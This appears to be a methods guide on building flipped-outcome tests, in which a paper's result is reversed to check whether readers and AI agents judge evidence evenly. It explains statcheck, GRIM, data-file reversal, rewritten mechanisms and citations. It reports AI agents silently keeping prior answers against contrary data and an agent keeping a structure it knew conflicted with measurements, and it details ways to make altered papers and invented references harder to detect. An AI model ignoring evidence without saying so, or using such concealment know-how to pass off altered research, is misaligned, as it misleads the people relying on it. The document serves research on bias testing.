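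If the graph is a picture, editing the text will not change it, so an agent that can read images will see the original curves above the reversed caption. An agent that receives only the extracted text may not see the graph, but may still receive words from the legend if the file stores them as text. The writer can redraw the graph from the daily counts, or from points measured in the picture if the paper does not give the counts. The original graph is also worth redrawing in the same style, so that only the result differs. Replacing the graph with a small table in both versions is less work.

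### Checks that a reader can run

A reader with a code tool can test many of these numbers in seconds. Statcheck is a free program that looks for inconsistent p-values. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) explain in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* that the program converts a paper to plain text and finds test results in the American Psychological Association's standard format. It then recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and compares it with the printed one.

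The invented paper could report its result in that format as "χ²(1, N = 400) = 5.33, p = .021". Statcheck would compute a p-value of 0.021 from the 5.33 and the 1 degree of freedom in brackets, so the result passes. If the writer chose 85 cases against 60 and changed the p-value to 0.009 but forgot to change the test statistic to 6.76, Statcheck would still compute 0.021 and report an inconsistency. It would label the inconsistency "gross" only if one p-value were significant and the other were not.

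Statcheck allows for rounding. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05. The exact p-value for 2.0 is 0.055, but the unrounded statistic could have been anything from 1.95 to 2.05, with p-values from 0.0613 down to 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Statcheck assumes two-sided tests by default, so it cannot detect a result in the wrong direction. It would not have flagged the one-sentence reversal of the invented trial. It also misses most results in tables, and it fails on some PDFs because the publisher has inserted signs such as "=" as images. It found about two thirds of the results that a manual search found in 49 articles.

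An inconsistent p-value is weak evidence that someone has altered a paper, because published papers often contain them. Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 results from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers containing these results had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. If the original version has such an error, the writer should correct it in both versions or leave it in both.

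*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a way to check whether a reported average is possible. If every person gives a whole-number answer, the total must be a whole number too. Brown and Heathers imagine 52 people with a mean score of 6.28. Multiplying the two gives a total of 326.56, which lies between 326 and 327. But 326/52 rounds to 6.27 and 327/52 rounds to 6.29, so no set of whole-number answers gives a mean of 6.28.

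The test usually works on means reported to two decimal places only when there are fewer than 100 people. It works on percentages reported to one decimal place for up to 1,000 people, so it can be used on the invented trial. A writer who mistakenly raised the 20% risk by a third would report 26.7%, which is 53.4 patients in a group of 200. That figure is impossible, because 53 patients are 26.5% of the group and 54 are 27.0%.

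The test can also catch a writer who moves percentages between groups of unequal size. In the version without dropouts, 60 of 194 placebo patients had delirium, or 30.9%. That percentage is impossible for the 186 supplement patients, because 57 patients would be 30.6% and 58 would be 31.2%. *GRIMMER*, part of the scrutiny package for the statistics program R, has a related test for standard deviations, which measure how much the patients varied. A writer who swaps two means, such as each group's mean days in hospital, should therefore swap their standard deviations too.

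Failing the GRIM test does not prove that anyone altered a paper. Brown and Heathers could apply it to 71 recent psychology articles, and 36 had at least one impossible mean. They obtained the data for nine articles and found a reporting error in each. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) includes the right sample size among the test's requirements. For example, 30.1% is impossible in a group of 200 but possible if four patients have missing data, since 59 of 196 is 30.1%.

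Like statcheck, the GRIM test cannot show which group should have the higher number. To check the direction, a reader has to recalculate the odds ratio from the counts, add up the subgroups and compare both with the text.

### Reversing the data files

When a paper comes with its data, an agent can recalculate everything. If the writer reverses the paper but not the data file, the agent will find the original result in the data. Kate Zhang and Yuante Li dealt with this problem in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, in which AI agents answered questions from biological data.

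Most of the questions concerned gene activity in individual cells. In one, the agent had to pick the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer was PECAM1. In one version of the data, Zhang and Li left the evidence intact and only shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers. In another, they removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1. In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, in every cell, so that PAX7 became the right answer.

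They had chosen a statistic for each question in advance, a practice called pre-registration. For this question, the statistic was a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the gene with the highest value was the answer. They recalculated it on every edited file and on the raw counts, since the files store the same measurements in several places. The check also eliminated four candidate questions because the original data did not support the official answer. Anyone reversing a paper could likewise choose a statistic in advance, such as the odds ratio, and calculate it from every table and file in both versions.

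A file with correct statistics could still contain traces of the original. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header, a short block of information that most people never look at. Some files also contained summaries calculated from the original data. Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program, which removed the summaries and standardised the headers. A reversed paper can contain similar traces. For example, the document's properties may still include the title "A sleep supplement prevents delirium after surgery".

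For the four questions with synthetic data, Zhang and Li could reverse the evidence with a rule whose effect they knew exactly. For one question, they swapped the labels of the cases and controls. The true difference changed from 2.40 to −2.40, and the estimates of one agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, changed from 1.87 to −1.87. Swapping labels works well when nothing else in the file depends on which group is which. Another of their rules recoded a genetic variable so that high values became low ones. Recoding would be a mistake in the invented trial, because swapping "delirium" and "no delirium" would give the intended odds ratio of 1.71 but leave 300 of the 400 patients with delirium.

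On the 18 questions with real data, agents running three Claude models gave the original answer in 95% of runs with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was the reverse of what they expected, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, the agent did not mention any conflict. In one run where it did, the agent found that a gene known from the eye's rod cells was most active in the cone cells. It correctly inferred that something was wrong with the data, concluding that the column "looks mis-annotated".

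Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, in both the data and the text. The agents' accuracy with the original data fell only from 94% to 91%, but their accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With the names hidden, they followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and two GPT-5.6 models showed a similar rise. Prior knowledge therefore seems to explain much of the earlier failure, although the codes also removed other clues that names provide. Hiding the names did not work for one question, where the models recognised the study from its background and still answered correctly without data in 80% of runs.

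A writer could try the same with the invented trial by calling the supplement "compound K" in both versions. This would keep readers from applying what they know about the product, but they would still learn from the background that it was meant to improve sleep.

The benchmark's scoring kept the original answers, so agents lost marks for following the reversed evidence. An AI judge that saw the original answer also penalised them. When it compared a run that followed the reversed evidence with one that did not, it favoured the first only about 11% of the time, counting ties as half. After Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the reference answer was not enough, the figure rose to 82%. If a flipped-outcome test asks the agent what the trial found, the researchers need to reverse the answer key too.

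## Rewriting the proposed mechanism

Even when its numbers are correct, a reversed paper still needs to explain its result. The authors devised their mechanism to explain the real finding, so it rarely explains the reversed one. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) defines a mechanistic hypothesis as an account of how processes interact to produce what researchers observe, and under what conditions. In its random sample of papers from high-impact journals, 70.2% offered a mechanism as an explanation, so most papers someone might want to reverse will contain one.

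How much to rewrite depends on what supports the mechanism. The mechanism may be only speculation in the discussion, or the authors may have measured the steps between cause and effect or run a separate experiment to test the explanation.

### Speculation in the discussion

The invented trial's mechanism is speculation, because the authors measured neither sleep nor inflammation. Its reversed version needs a story that ends in more delirium, such as daytime sedation:

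> The supplement probably did harm by causing daytime sedation. Sedation keeps patients inactive, which can disturb the brain after an operation.

This version keeps the original's hedges ("probably" and "can") and is only two words longer. The sentence about better sleep and inflammation has to be cut, although it is still true.

The new mechanism must also fit the rest of the paper. In the invented side-effect figures, 30 supplement patients and 12 placebo patients were drowsy in the daytime. These figures support the new mechanism but not the original one, so the reversed version has the better-supported explanation. However, the supplement group had only 18 more drowsy patients but 20 more cases of delirium, so drowsiness could not explain all the harm even if it made all 18 delirious. The simplest solution is to leave the drowsiness figures out of both versions.

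The new mechanism can also conflict with the timing of the result. According to the caption of Figure 1, the groups differ from the second day onwards. That fits the original mechanism, since inflammation takes a day or two to build up after an operation, but the sedation proposed in its place should begin with the first dose. The writer could explain the delay by adding that drowsiness builds up over repeated doses.

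It may seem easier to keep the original story and reverse one of its steps. To see which one, give each step +1 if more of the cause produces more of the effect, and −1 if it produces less. The supplement improves sleep (+1), better sleep lowers inflammation (−1), and inflammation promotes delirium (+1). The direction of the whole chain is the product:

(+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1,

which means less delirium. Reversing any one step makes the product +1, while reversing two brings the benefit back. But if the writer reverses the middle step, better sleep causes inflammation, and if they reverse the last, inflammation protects the brain. Both contradict ordinary biology. The only step that can reasonably change is the first, so that the supplement disrupts sleep. That is an odd thing for a sleep supplement to do, though not an impossible one.

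### Measured steps

Suppose the authors had recorded how long patients slept and measured their C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, on the third day. The reversed version could treat these invented measurements in several ways. Each pair lists the supplement group first.

| Version | Hours of sleep | C-reactive protein, mg/L | Explanation the paper needs |
|---|---|---|---|
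| Original | 6.5 / 5.7 | 90 / 120 | Better sleep lowered inflammation |
| Reversed, both measurements kept | 6.5 / 5.7 | 90 / 120 | Sedation outweighed two benefits |
| Reversed, inflammation exchanged | 6.5 / 5.7 | 120 / 90 | Sedated patients caught chest infections |
| Reversed, both exchanged | 5.7 / 6.5 | 120 / 90 | The supplement disrupted sleep |

If both measurements are kept, the group with better sleep and less inflammation strangely has more delirium. Swapping only the inflammation values makes them consistent with the delirium counts, but better sleep then accompanies more inflammation, so the sedation explanation needs an extra step. That step could be that inactive patients are more prone to chest infections, which raise inflammation. A reader would then expect those infections among the side effects.

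Exchanging both measurements stays closest to the original. The differences are the same size as before, the paper's general biology still holds, and the background sentence about poor sleep as a cause of delirium still fits. However, the sleep supplement now shortens sleep by 0.8 hours a night, which some readers will find hard to believe.

Measurements from before the operation should stay where they are, like the patients' ages. If the paper also estimates how much of the benefit came from lower inflammation, that estimate can become a share of the harm only if the inflammation values have also switched groups.

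An AI agent rewriting the mechanism may notice that the measurements conflict with the explanation and still leave the conflict unresolved. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent working out the structure of a molecule. The agent's proposed structure should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and kept the structure as its final answer.

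### A mechanism with its own experiment

Suppose the authors had also tested whether better sleep prevents delirium. They gave earplugs and eye masks to 40 new patients, none of whom took the supplement, and compared them with 40 others. The patients with earplugs slept longer, and 6 of them developed delirium, against 14 of the others.

Whether this experiment can stay depends on the new mechanism. If the supplement now does harm by disrupting sleep, the experiment still supports the explanation and can stay almost word for word. If the supplement does harm through sedation, the experiment tests a mechanism that the discussion no longer proposes. Reversing its result would make things worse, because the paper would then report that earplugs cause delirium.

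If a step in the mechanism changes, any experiment on that step has to change too. For example, if the authors recorded brain activity to show that the supplement deepens sleep, the recordings now have to show that it makes sleep shallower.

Some experiments test the whole chain. For example, nurses might have woken half of a new group of supplement patients during the night to see whether the benefit disappeared when the extra sleep did. In the reversed paper, the supplement already ruins sleep, so waking them makes no sense. Researchers with that result would more likely have tried to restore sleep, which is a different procedure. In such a case, the writer should cut the experiment from both versions or choose another paper.

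### Is there always an opposite story?

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a report on surveys of US soldiers in the Second World War. He listed several findings that looked too obvious to be worth the money. Grogan-Kaylor quotes some of them in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, including that better-educated men had more psychoneurotic symptoms and that Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands. Lazarsfeld then revealed that every statement was "the direct opposite of what actually was found", so it was the less-educated men who had more symptoms.

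A later version of the list on Read the Sequences, a site of essays about reasoning, gives a ready explanation beside each false finding. One false finding is that soldiers were more eager to go home during the fighting than after it, because they knew they were in mortal danger. The real finding was the opposite, which is just as easy to explain, since after the fighting they no longer had a reason to be there.

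Not all of Lazarsfeld's statements were strict reversals. The survey found that Southerners were no better than Northerners at adjusting to the heat, which is a lack of difference rather than the opposite difference. The list was also a rhetorical device, not an experiment, so it provides no figures on how many readers it would fool. In a LessWrong discussion of it, *Hindsight Devalues Science*, one reader judged four of six statements correctly, but someone guessing would do at least that well about a third of the time. Someone in the discussion also suggested flipping a coin to decide whether to reverse each statement, so that readers cannot get them all right just by suspecting a trick. The same precaution would help in a flipped-outcome test with several papers.

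Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, ran an experiment with 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area, using 12 findings about which teaching practices are associated with better results. Some volunteers tried to pick the real finding from two opposites, others read a single finding that was either real or reversed, and others read a single finding with an explanation. All rated how obvious the finding was. They could not always tell the real findings from the reversed ones, and an explanation tended to make a finding seem more obvious. Knowing more about teaching had no consistent effect.

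This supports the idea that a reversed result can look natural when it comes with a mechanism, but "not always" could still mean that many answers were correct. How obvious a reader finds a result is also different from how strictly they judge the study, since they can find the result obvious and still object to the sample size.

In the first experiment in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and how each had answered five questions about taking risks. Half the students read that the successful man took risks, and half that he was cautious. They all then wrote their own explanations of the pattern. Students who saw the successful risk-taker often described a brave man saving people from a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. The others often described a man who weighed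 the dangers while a reckless colleague rushed in.

Forty of the students then learned that the case studies were fictitious, and Anderson and colleagues asked them how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters really choose the risky option. Students who had explained why risk-taking helps estimated that successful firefighters choose it 36.0 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones, while those who had explained why caution helps estimated 1.3 points less often. Ten other students, who had seen no cases, estimated 25.5 points more often.

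Both stories were therefore available, but students already favoured the story of the brave firefighter. After learning that the cases were fictitious, those who had defended caution believed on average in almost no relationship. One student who had seen the risk-taker succeed warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although other students in the same experiment had been explaining that negative relationship without much trouble.

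The second experiment tested whether writing an explanation makes a belief more durable. Of 60 students, 40 learned that the cases were fictitious, and half of those had first written an explanation. They predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer new questions about risk. The predictions of students who had seen opposite patterns were 67.6 points apart if they had written an explanation and 36.0 points apart if they hadn't. Each group had only ten students, but the effect was also significant when Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures of belief.

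A mechanism can affect what people believe even after the evidence for it is gone. A writer who has just studied the original paper may find the opposite explanation weak because they have absorbed the first one, so a colleague who has not seen the original is a better judge of it. For the same reason, it is better not to show both versions to the same person, who may still be influenced by the first explanation in the second session.

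None of these experiments shows that every result has a good opposite explanation. They were about soldiers, teachers and firefighters, and most people have plenty of conflicting common-sense beliefs about them. People also accept contradictory proverbs. *Obvious Theories* describes students who mostly rated "Fear is stronger than love" as true, while "Love is stronger than fear" also got a majority. A pharmacologist has less freedom to explain an opposite result. If a trial found that insulin raised blood sugar instead of lowering it, an informed reader would suspect that somebody had swapped the labels.

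### Explanations written by language models

A writer will often ask a language model for the new mechanism, and models readily argue for false conclusions. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a benchmark on logical fallacies, has a model invent scientific-sounding facts to support a given wrong answer. The prompt recommends twisting a kernel of truth and adding fake statistics and made-up study names. This approach works poorly for a reversed paper because it would give the new mechanism precise evidence that the original lacked.

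Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how persuasive such explanations are. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argue for both the right answer and a wrong answer to each of 100 everyday multiple-choice questions. People rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by a little under half a point. It lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other, perhaps because an argument for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs arguing for. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers shrank from almost two points to about one.

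Language models also rated wrong answers higher after reading a supporting argument, by 0.8 to 1.0 points, but unlike people, they rated the right answers higher too. If this carries over to scientific papers, a mechanism will make a surprising reversed result more believable, but not as believable as the original. Palta and colleagues acknowledge that science may be different because facts constrain its arguments more tightly.

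Explanations may also contain less information about the result than they appear to. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model explain planned machine-learning experiments and then forecast the results. In 72 experiments on predicting the toxicity of chemicals, the average forecast error was 0.0206 with only a description of the experiment, 0.0204 with the explanation added, and 0.0202 with an explanation borrowed from another run. Both kinds of explanation made repeated forecasts agree more closely, by 64.5% for the right explanation and 59.1% for the borrowed one.

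The borrowed explanations came from the same task and planned change, so many of them probably fitted almost as well. In a separate check, a mechanism the researchers knew to be true did improve the forecasts. Traces of a true mechanism left in the paper could therefore help an agent work out the real result, even if the usual speculation would not.

### Does easy explanation make reversal safe?

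If people can explain almost any result after the fact, the reversed paper can arguably have a mechanism as natural as the original one, and readers cannot use the mechanism to tell which version is real. The paper also loses no evidence, because the original mechanism was speculation too, made up after the result was known. A plausible reason is evidently a poor guide to whether the thing it explains happened. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) mentions research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices after experimenters had secretly changed the outcome.

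The argument works fairly well for speculation about an unsettled question. It fails when the mechanism is textbook knowledge, as with insulin. It also fails when measurements or experiments support the original mechanism, because replacing it then does remove evidence. As BrainBench's altered abstracts showed, the background alone can also make a reversed result look unlikely, and a clever explanation may not overcome that.

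Even when both mechanisms are possible, one may be better than the other. A reader may then criticise the reversed version more because its explanation is worse, which is not bias. A well-matched mechanism has about as many steps as the original, relies on equally well-known biology, has similar support in the paper's own data and explains the timing equally well. The writer can draft several mechanisms for each version, ask people who have seen only that version to rate how well each one explains the result, and use a pair with similar ratings.

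*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI weakens the link between looking convincing and being true, because developers optimise models to produce text that people find plausible. *Position* (2026) describes a related hazard, narrative collapse, in which a model presents one settled story when the evidence fits several mechanisms. A new mechanism could therefore be smoother than the original, which would make the reversed version more persuasive. It could also be vaguer, if the writer avoids details for fear of getting them wrong. Both differences shrink if the same person or model also rewords the original mechanism.

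Xie and colleagues' scoring method can be adapted to catch vague mechanisms. They gave each mechanism to a separate model that had not seen the data and asked whether a change in conditions would raise the outcome, lower it or leave it unchanged. The model was right about 97% of the time when given true mechanisms with their equations. Given the same mechanisms in words alone, it was right 88% of the time on easier tasks and 83% on harder ones. Given mechanisms that the best AI agent had inferred from data, it was right 65% and 51% of the time. Writing a mechanism for a known result is easier than inferring one, but an agent could still write one that predicts the wrong direction of effect.

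For the invented trial, the writer would remove the result and phrases that reveal it, such as "did harm", then ask readers how likely the supplement is to raise the risk of delirium. Readers of the sedation story should rate harm about as likely as readers of the inflammation story rate benefit. If readers of the sedation story are evenly split on whether the supplement raises the risk, the story is too vague.

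### Choosing a remedy

The writer can propose a new mechanism, use one that is compatible with both results, or remove the mechanism from both versions of the paper.

| Remedy | Original version | Reversed version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mechanism | Better sleep lowered inflammation | Sedation kept patients inactive | The explanations may differ in quality |
| Shared mechanism | The supplement affects sleep and alertness, which influence delirium | Same text | It does not explain the direction |
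| No mechanism | Nothing | Nothing | The paper is less realistic |

Writing a new mechanism takes the most work and may require new supporting citations, but it lets the test show whether readers judge an explanation more strictly when they dislike the result it explains. This matters because a biased reader can find plenty to object to in a discussion section.

Using the same mechanism in both versions guarantees identical wording, but readers may fairly complain that it explains nothing, since it would fit any result. They may also supply their own explanation. Anderson and New suggest in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* that belief may depend on which causal arguments come to mind more easily. Most readers will think of how a sleep supplement could prevent delirium sooner than how it could cause it, so the same vague sentence may support the original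 version more than the reversed one.

Removing the mechanism leaves readers with the same gap to fill, but it takes the least work and adds no new text that could differ in quality. It works best for speculation, which the writer can delete without touching the results. If the authors measured sleep and inflammation, the writer must also delete those measurements and the methods for collecting them, and both versions lose evidence that a reviewer would normally want to see. When the test is mainly of whether readers judge the methods evenly, removing a speculative mechanism is usually the best choice.

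Researchers who can do more runs could test one pair of papers with mechanisms and another pair without. If readers are stricter with the reversed version in both pairs, a badly written mechanism cannot be the whole reason. If they are stricter only when the mechanisms are included, the new explanation may be worse than the old one, and the writer should check it before concluding that the readers are biased.

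## Earlier studies and the reference list

A discussion section usually compares the new result with earlier ones. After reversing the invented trial's result, the writer has to revise this comparison but still describe each earlier study accurately, since those studies have not changed.

### What citations do

A citation can support the new result, contrast with it, supply a method or give background. Suppose the invented paper cites a checklist for diagnosing delirium and a survey of how common delirium is after surgery. Both citations would be there whatever the result, so they can stay word for word. Studies A and B are in the discussion because they support the original result, and at least one of them doesn't support the new one.

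A study cited as a contrast may also end up agreeing with the reversed result. Suppose the original paper cited Study C, in which the supplement increased delirium in nursing homes, and dismissed it because the dose was too high. The reversed result agrees with Study C, so the authors would no longer have a reason to dismiss it. A study that found no effect would contrast with both versions.

A paper may cite Study B in the introduction as the reason for running the trial and again in the discussion as support for the result. If the result is reversed, only the citation in the discussion has to change.

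Scite, a citation index described by Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021), sorts citations in a similar way. It shows the text around each citation and a model's classification of the citation as supporting, contrasting with or only mentioning the earlier work. The database contains more than 880 million classified citation statements, so a writer can see how other papers have used a reference before deciding how to use it in the reversed paper.

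### Turning agreement into conflict

In the original version, the result "agrees with" Studies A and B. If the reversed version blames sedation for the harm, the passage could read:

> The result conflicts with Study B, in which the same supplement reduced delirium in intensive care. It also seems to conflict with Study A, in which patients who slept well had less delirium. Patients in intensive care are often already sedated, so the supplement may have made little difference to their alertness.

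Study B clearly conflicts with the reversed result because it tested the same supplement. Study A did not involve the supplement, so whether it supports the reversed result depends on the proposed mechanism. If the proposed mechanism is that the supplement disrupted sleep, Study A supports the result, and "agrees with Study A" is correct again. The writer should settle the mechanism before rewriting the citations.

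The last sentence of the passage has no counterpart in the original, because authors rarely feel the need to explain why an earlier study agrees with them. Dorothy Bishop gives a personal example in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*. In talks about children's language problems, she used to cite three twin studies that had found a strong genetic effect. For a year or two she forgot to mention another twin study with very different findings, even though she had worked with its authors. She looked for an explanation of the odd result only when she was writing a review that had to make sense of the conflict.

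A reversed paper that explains away Study B is therefore realistic, but its discussion is longer than the original's and gives readers an extra claim to criticise. The writer can cut the explanation, or add to the original paper a sentence of similar length about why the supplement might work in both groups of patients.

### Leftovers among the citations

Many leftovers are in the few words that connect the new result to an old one.

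| Original wording | Problem after the reversal | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "consistent with Study B" | Study B found a benefit | "in contrast to Study B" |
| "replicates Study B" | A trial that found harm has not replicated a benefit | "does not replicate Study B" |
| "extends Study B to surgical patients" | It implies that the benefit extends to them | "tests the supplement from Study B in surgical patients" |
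| "Study B also found an effect on delirium" | "Also" hides the fact that the effects were opposite | "Study B found the opposite effect on delirium" |

Some citations are only a number after a claim, as in "Sleep supplements can protect the brain [12]", so searching for the studies' names will miss them. It is safer to start from the reference list and check every place the paper cites each entry.

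Titles in the reference list can also show the direction of a result. If Study B is called "A sleep supplement reduces delirium in intensive care", the writer cannot cite it for the claim that the supplement has harmed patients before, but can cite it in a sentence about conflicting results. The writer should not change "reduces" to "increases" in the title, because no paper with that title exists. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark of false references, classifies titles that differ from a real one by a word or two as among the errors that take a person the most effort to detect. But an agent that looks up the altered title will probably find the real one immediately.

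It is just as tempting to reverse what the paper reports about Study B, so that Study B agrees with the new result. Published papers do contain errors of this kind. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper about mice with a human gene. The paper cited an earlier study as showing that the gene's protein was absent from the gut, when that study had found plenty of it in the colon. *How Are Citations Wrong?* also cites a review of medical journals, which estimated that about a quarter of citations misrepresent their source in some way and about 12% do so seriously. A misdescribed study is therefore weak evidence that somebody has reversed a paper, but a reader can still fairly criticise the mistake.

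### How one-sided citations are

A real paper's references often favour its own conclusion, so the reversed version starts with a list that favours the opposite one. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) examined an extreme case, the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations about it, of which 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

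The laboratory evidence was much more mixed. Four papers had data supporting the claim and six had data that weakened or refuted it, yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain the difference, because two of the six critical papers came from the same group as the four supportive ones. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors who cited supportive work also cited the equivalent critical work, five of the six critical papers became authorities in the network.

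Greenberg also found papers that cited evidence but changed its meaning. One study had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and in only a few muscle fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Other authors stated a hypothesis as fact, citing papers that had only suggested it.

The 94% comes from a single claim, so it is not an estimate for science in general. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, shows a similar pattern. In a network of 72 studies, an article that questioned the operation received only two citations.

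*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx et al., 2017) combined evidence from 52 studies of citation bias. Papers with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without, and papers whose authors concluded that their hypothesis was right received 2.7 times as many. The evidence was strongest in the biomedical sciences. The James Lind Library's *Citation bias* notes that the quality of the research was unrelated to how often others cited it. A writer who wants equally strong references on both sides should therefore compare the studies' methods and sizes instead of their citation counts.

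A reference list that mostly disagrees with the paper need not look suspicious, though. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that studies reporting harm from this chemical, which is used in plastics, were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited. But papers showed no clear preference for citing studies with the same outcome as their own (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.42). Papers on both sides seem to have cited the popular studies.

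### Four ways to handle the references

The simplest solution is to keep the real references and present the reversed result as contradicting them, as in the passage about Studies A and B. A reader with a search tool will find that every reference exists and that the paper describes it correctly. However, two earlier studies support the original result and at least one contradicts the reversed result, so a reader may reasonably find the reversed conclusion less convincing.

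Another solution is to replace Studies A and B with real studies that agree with the reversed result. These can be hard to find because researchers and journals publish unwelcome results less often. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* cites an analysis of registered antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, only 3 were published as negative, and 5 were published as positive. Most such negative trials find no clear benefit. But the reversed version of the invented trial needs studies that found harm, which are probably even scarcer.

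The studies the writer does find may also be smaller or less relevant than the ones they replace. A reader who searches for the supplement and delirium will soon find Study B and can fairly ask why the paper leaves out the most relevant earlier trial. This criticism would apply to both versions only if the original also left out an equally relevant study.

It is better to choose a question on which earlier studies disagree. Suppose Study C was as large and careful as Study B, and both versions cite the two studies without dismissing either. The original could read:

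> The result agrees with Study B, in which the supplement reduced delirium, and conflicts with Study C, in which it increased delirium.

If a sentence says that the result agrees with one earlier study and conflicts with another, the writer can reverse it by exchanging "agrees" and "conflicts". The reference list stays the same, every entry is real, and each version has one study for it and one against it. Mahoney used an evenly divided bibliography in the 1977 experiment on referees. A divided literature also makes the reversed result less likely to look strange to someone who knows the field.

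The drawback is that the writer has fewer papers to choose from. Finding out whether a literature is divided also takes some work, because citation counts can mislead. Someone who counted citations in Greenberg's network would have thought the question settled, although six of the ten papers with data were critical. The writer should find the studies that collected data and read their results. Scite's contrasting citations are a reasonable place to start, but they will miss any study that everyone has ignored.

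The last solution is to invent references. The writer can then give both versions equal support by making up a Study B that found harm to match the one that found a benefit. But a reader who searches for the invented study will find that it does not exist, and will have good reason to distrust the whole paper.

| Solution | What a search can show | Support for the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the references and report a conflict | They are real and match their descriptions | More for the original |
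| Select studies on the other side | They are real, but the paper omits others | Equal only if the new studies are equally strong |
| Choose a divided question | They are real, and both sides are there | About equal |
| Invent references | They do not exist | Equal until someone searches |

When no suitable divided question is available, keeping the real references is usually the best alternative, because the imbalance is at least visible and the researchers can ask about methods and conclusions separately. Invented references are acceptable only if the reader cannot search and both versions use them. In that case, names such as "Study A" are safer than realistic ones because nobody will mistake them for real papers. Researchers who mainly want to know how readers judge the methods can delete the comparison with earlier studies from both versions.

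### How well models check references

AI models now routinely check whether references exist, partly because models invent so many themselves. Kim and colleagues mention an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Their benchmark tests whether models can tell real references from false ones. It has 2,526 references, and each false one is false in one of 14 ways.

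| Checker | False references flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

With search, GPT-5.1 caught more false references but also wrongly flagged more correct ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. The combined system in the last row did much better. Kim and colleagues regard its score as an upper limit, since they developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark. The models are from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

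An invented reference is therefore unlikely to go undetected. If a checker catches 91.6% of false references and its mistakes are independent, a paper with two invented references has less than a 1% chance of getting both past it. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught about 72% of false references, both in a set constructed for the study and in one from real manuscripts. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches scholarly databases and compares the records it finds with the citation. The system sorted physics references into exact matches, minor errors and major errors with 88.9% accuracy.

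False alarms are a problem even when every reference is real. At a rate of 16.1%, an agent would wrongly doubt about 6 of 40 references. The doubts should be similar in both versions of the paper if the reference lists are the same, but they may differ if the writer has replaced references in only one version. Recent papers are especially at risk of being wrongly doubted, because most of the models were too quick to flag papers published after their training data ended.

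A reference to a real paper can still be misleading. Liu and colleagues tested whether eight models could detect this, using 1,453 pairs of passages, one from a citing paper and one from the work it cited. About a third of the citations were correct. The rest contained errors, mostly introduced by people on purpose. One category of error, "Opposite", covered claims that reversed the source's findings.

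The models separated correct from incorrect citations well, scoring 92 to 97 with reasoning turned on, where 100 means no mistakes. They were worse at naming the type of error, and scored only 62 to 75 for "Opposite". A model that flags a reversed claim but labels it as another type of error loses marks here, so these scores do not measure how many reversals the models missed.

Liu and colleagues gave the models the relevant passage, whereas an agent reviewing a paper has to find it first. This may be difficult if the cited article is behind a paywall, but the abstract is usually free and is enough to show that Study B found a benefit.

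### Finding the original

An agent that can look up references can also look up the paper it is reading. Deleting the registration number removes the easiest way to find the original, but searching for the title may work nearly as well. A search for "A sleep supplement increases delirium after surgery" will probably return the original, because only one important word has changed. A neutral title helps only a little, since it still names the supplement, the illness and the operation.

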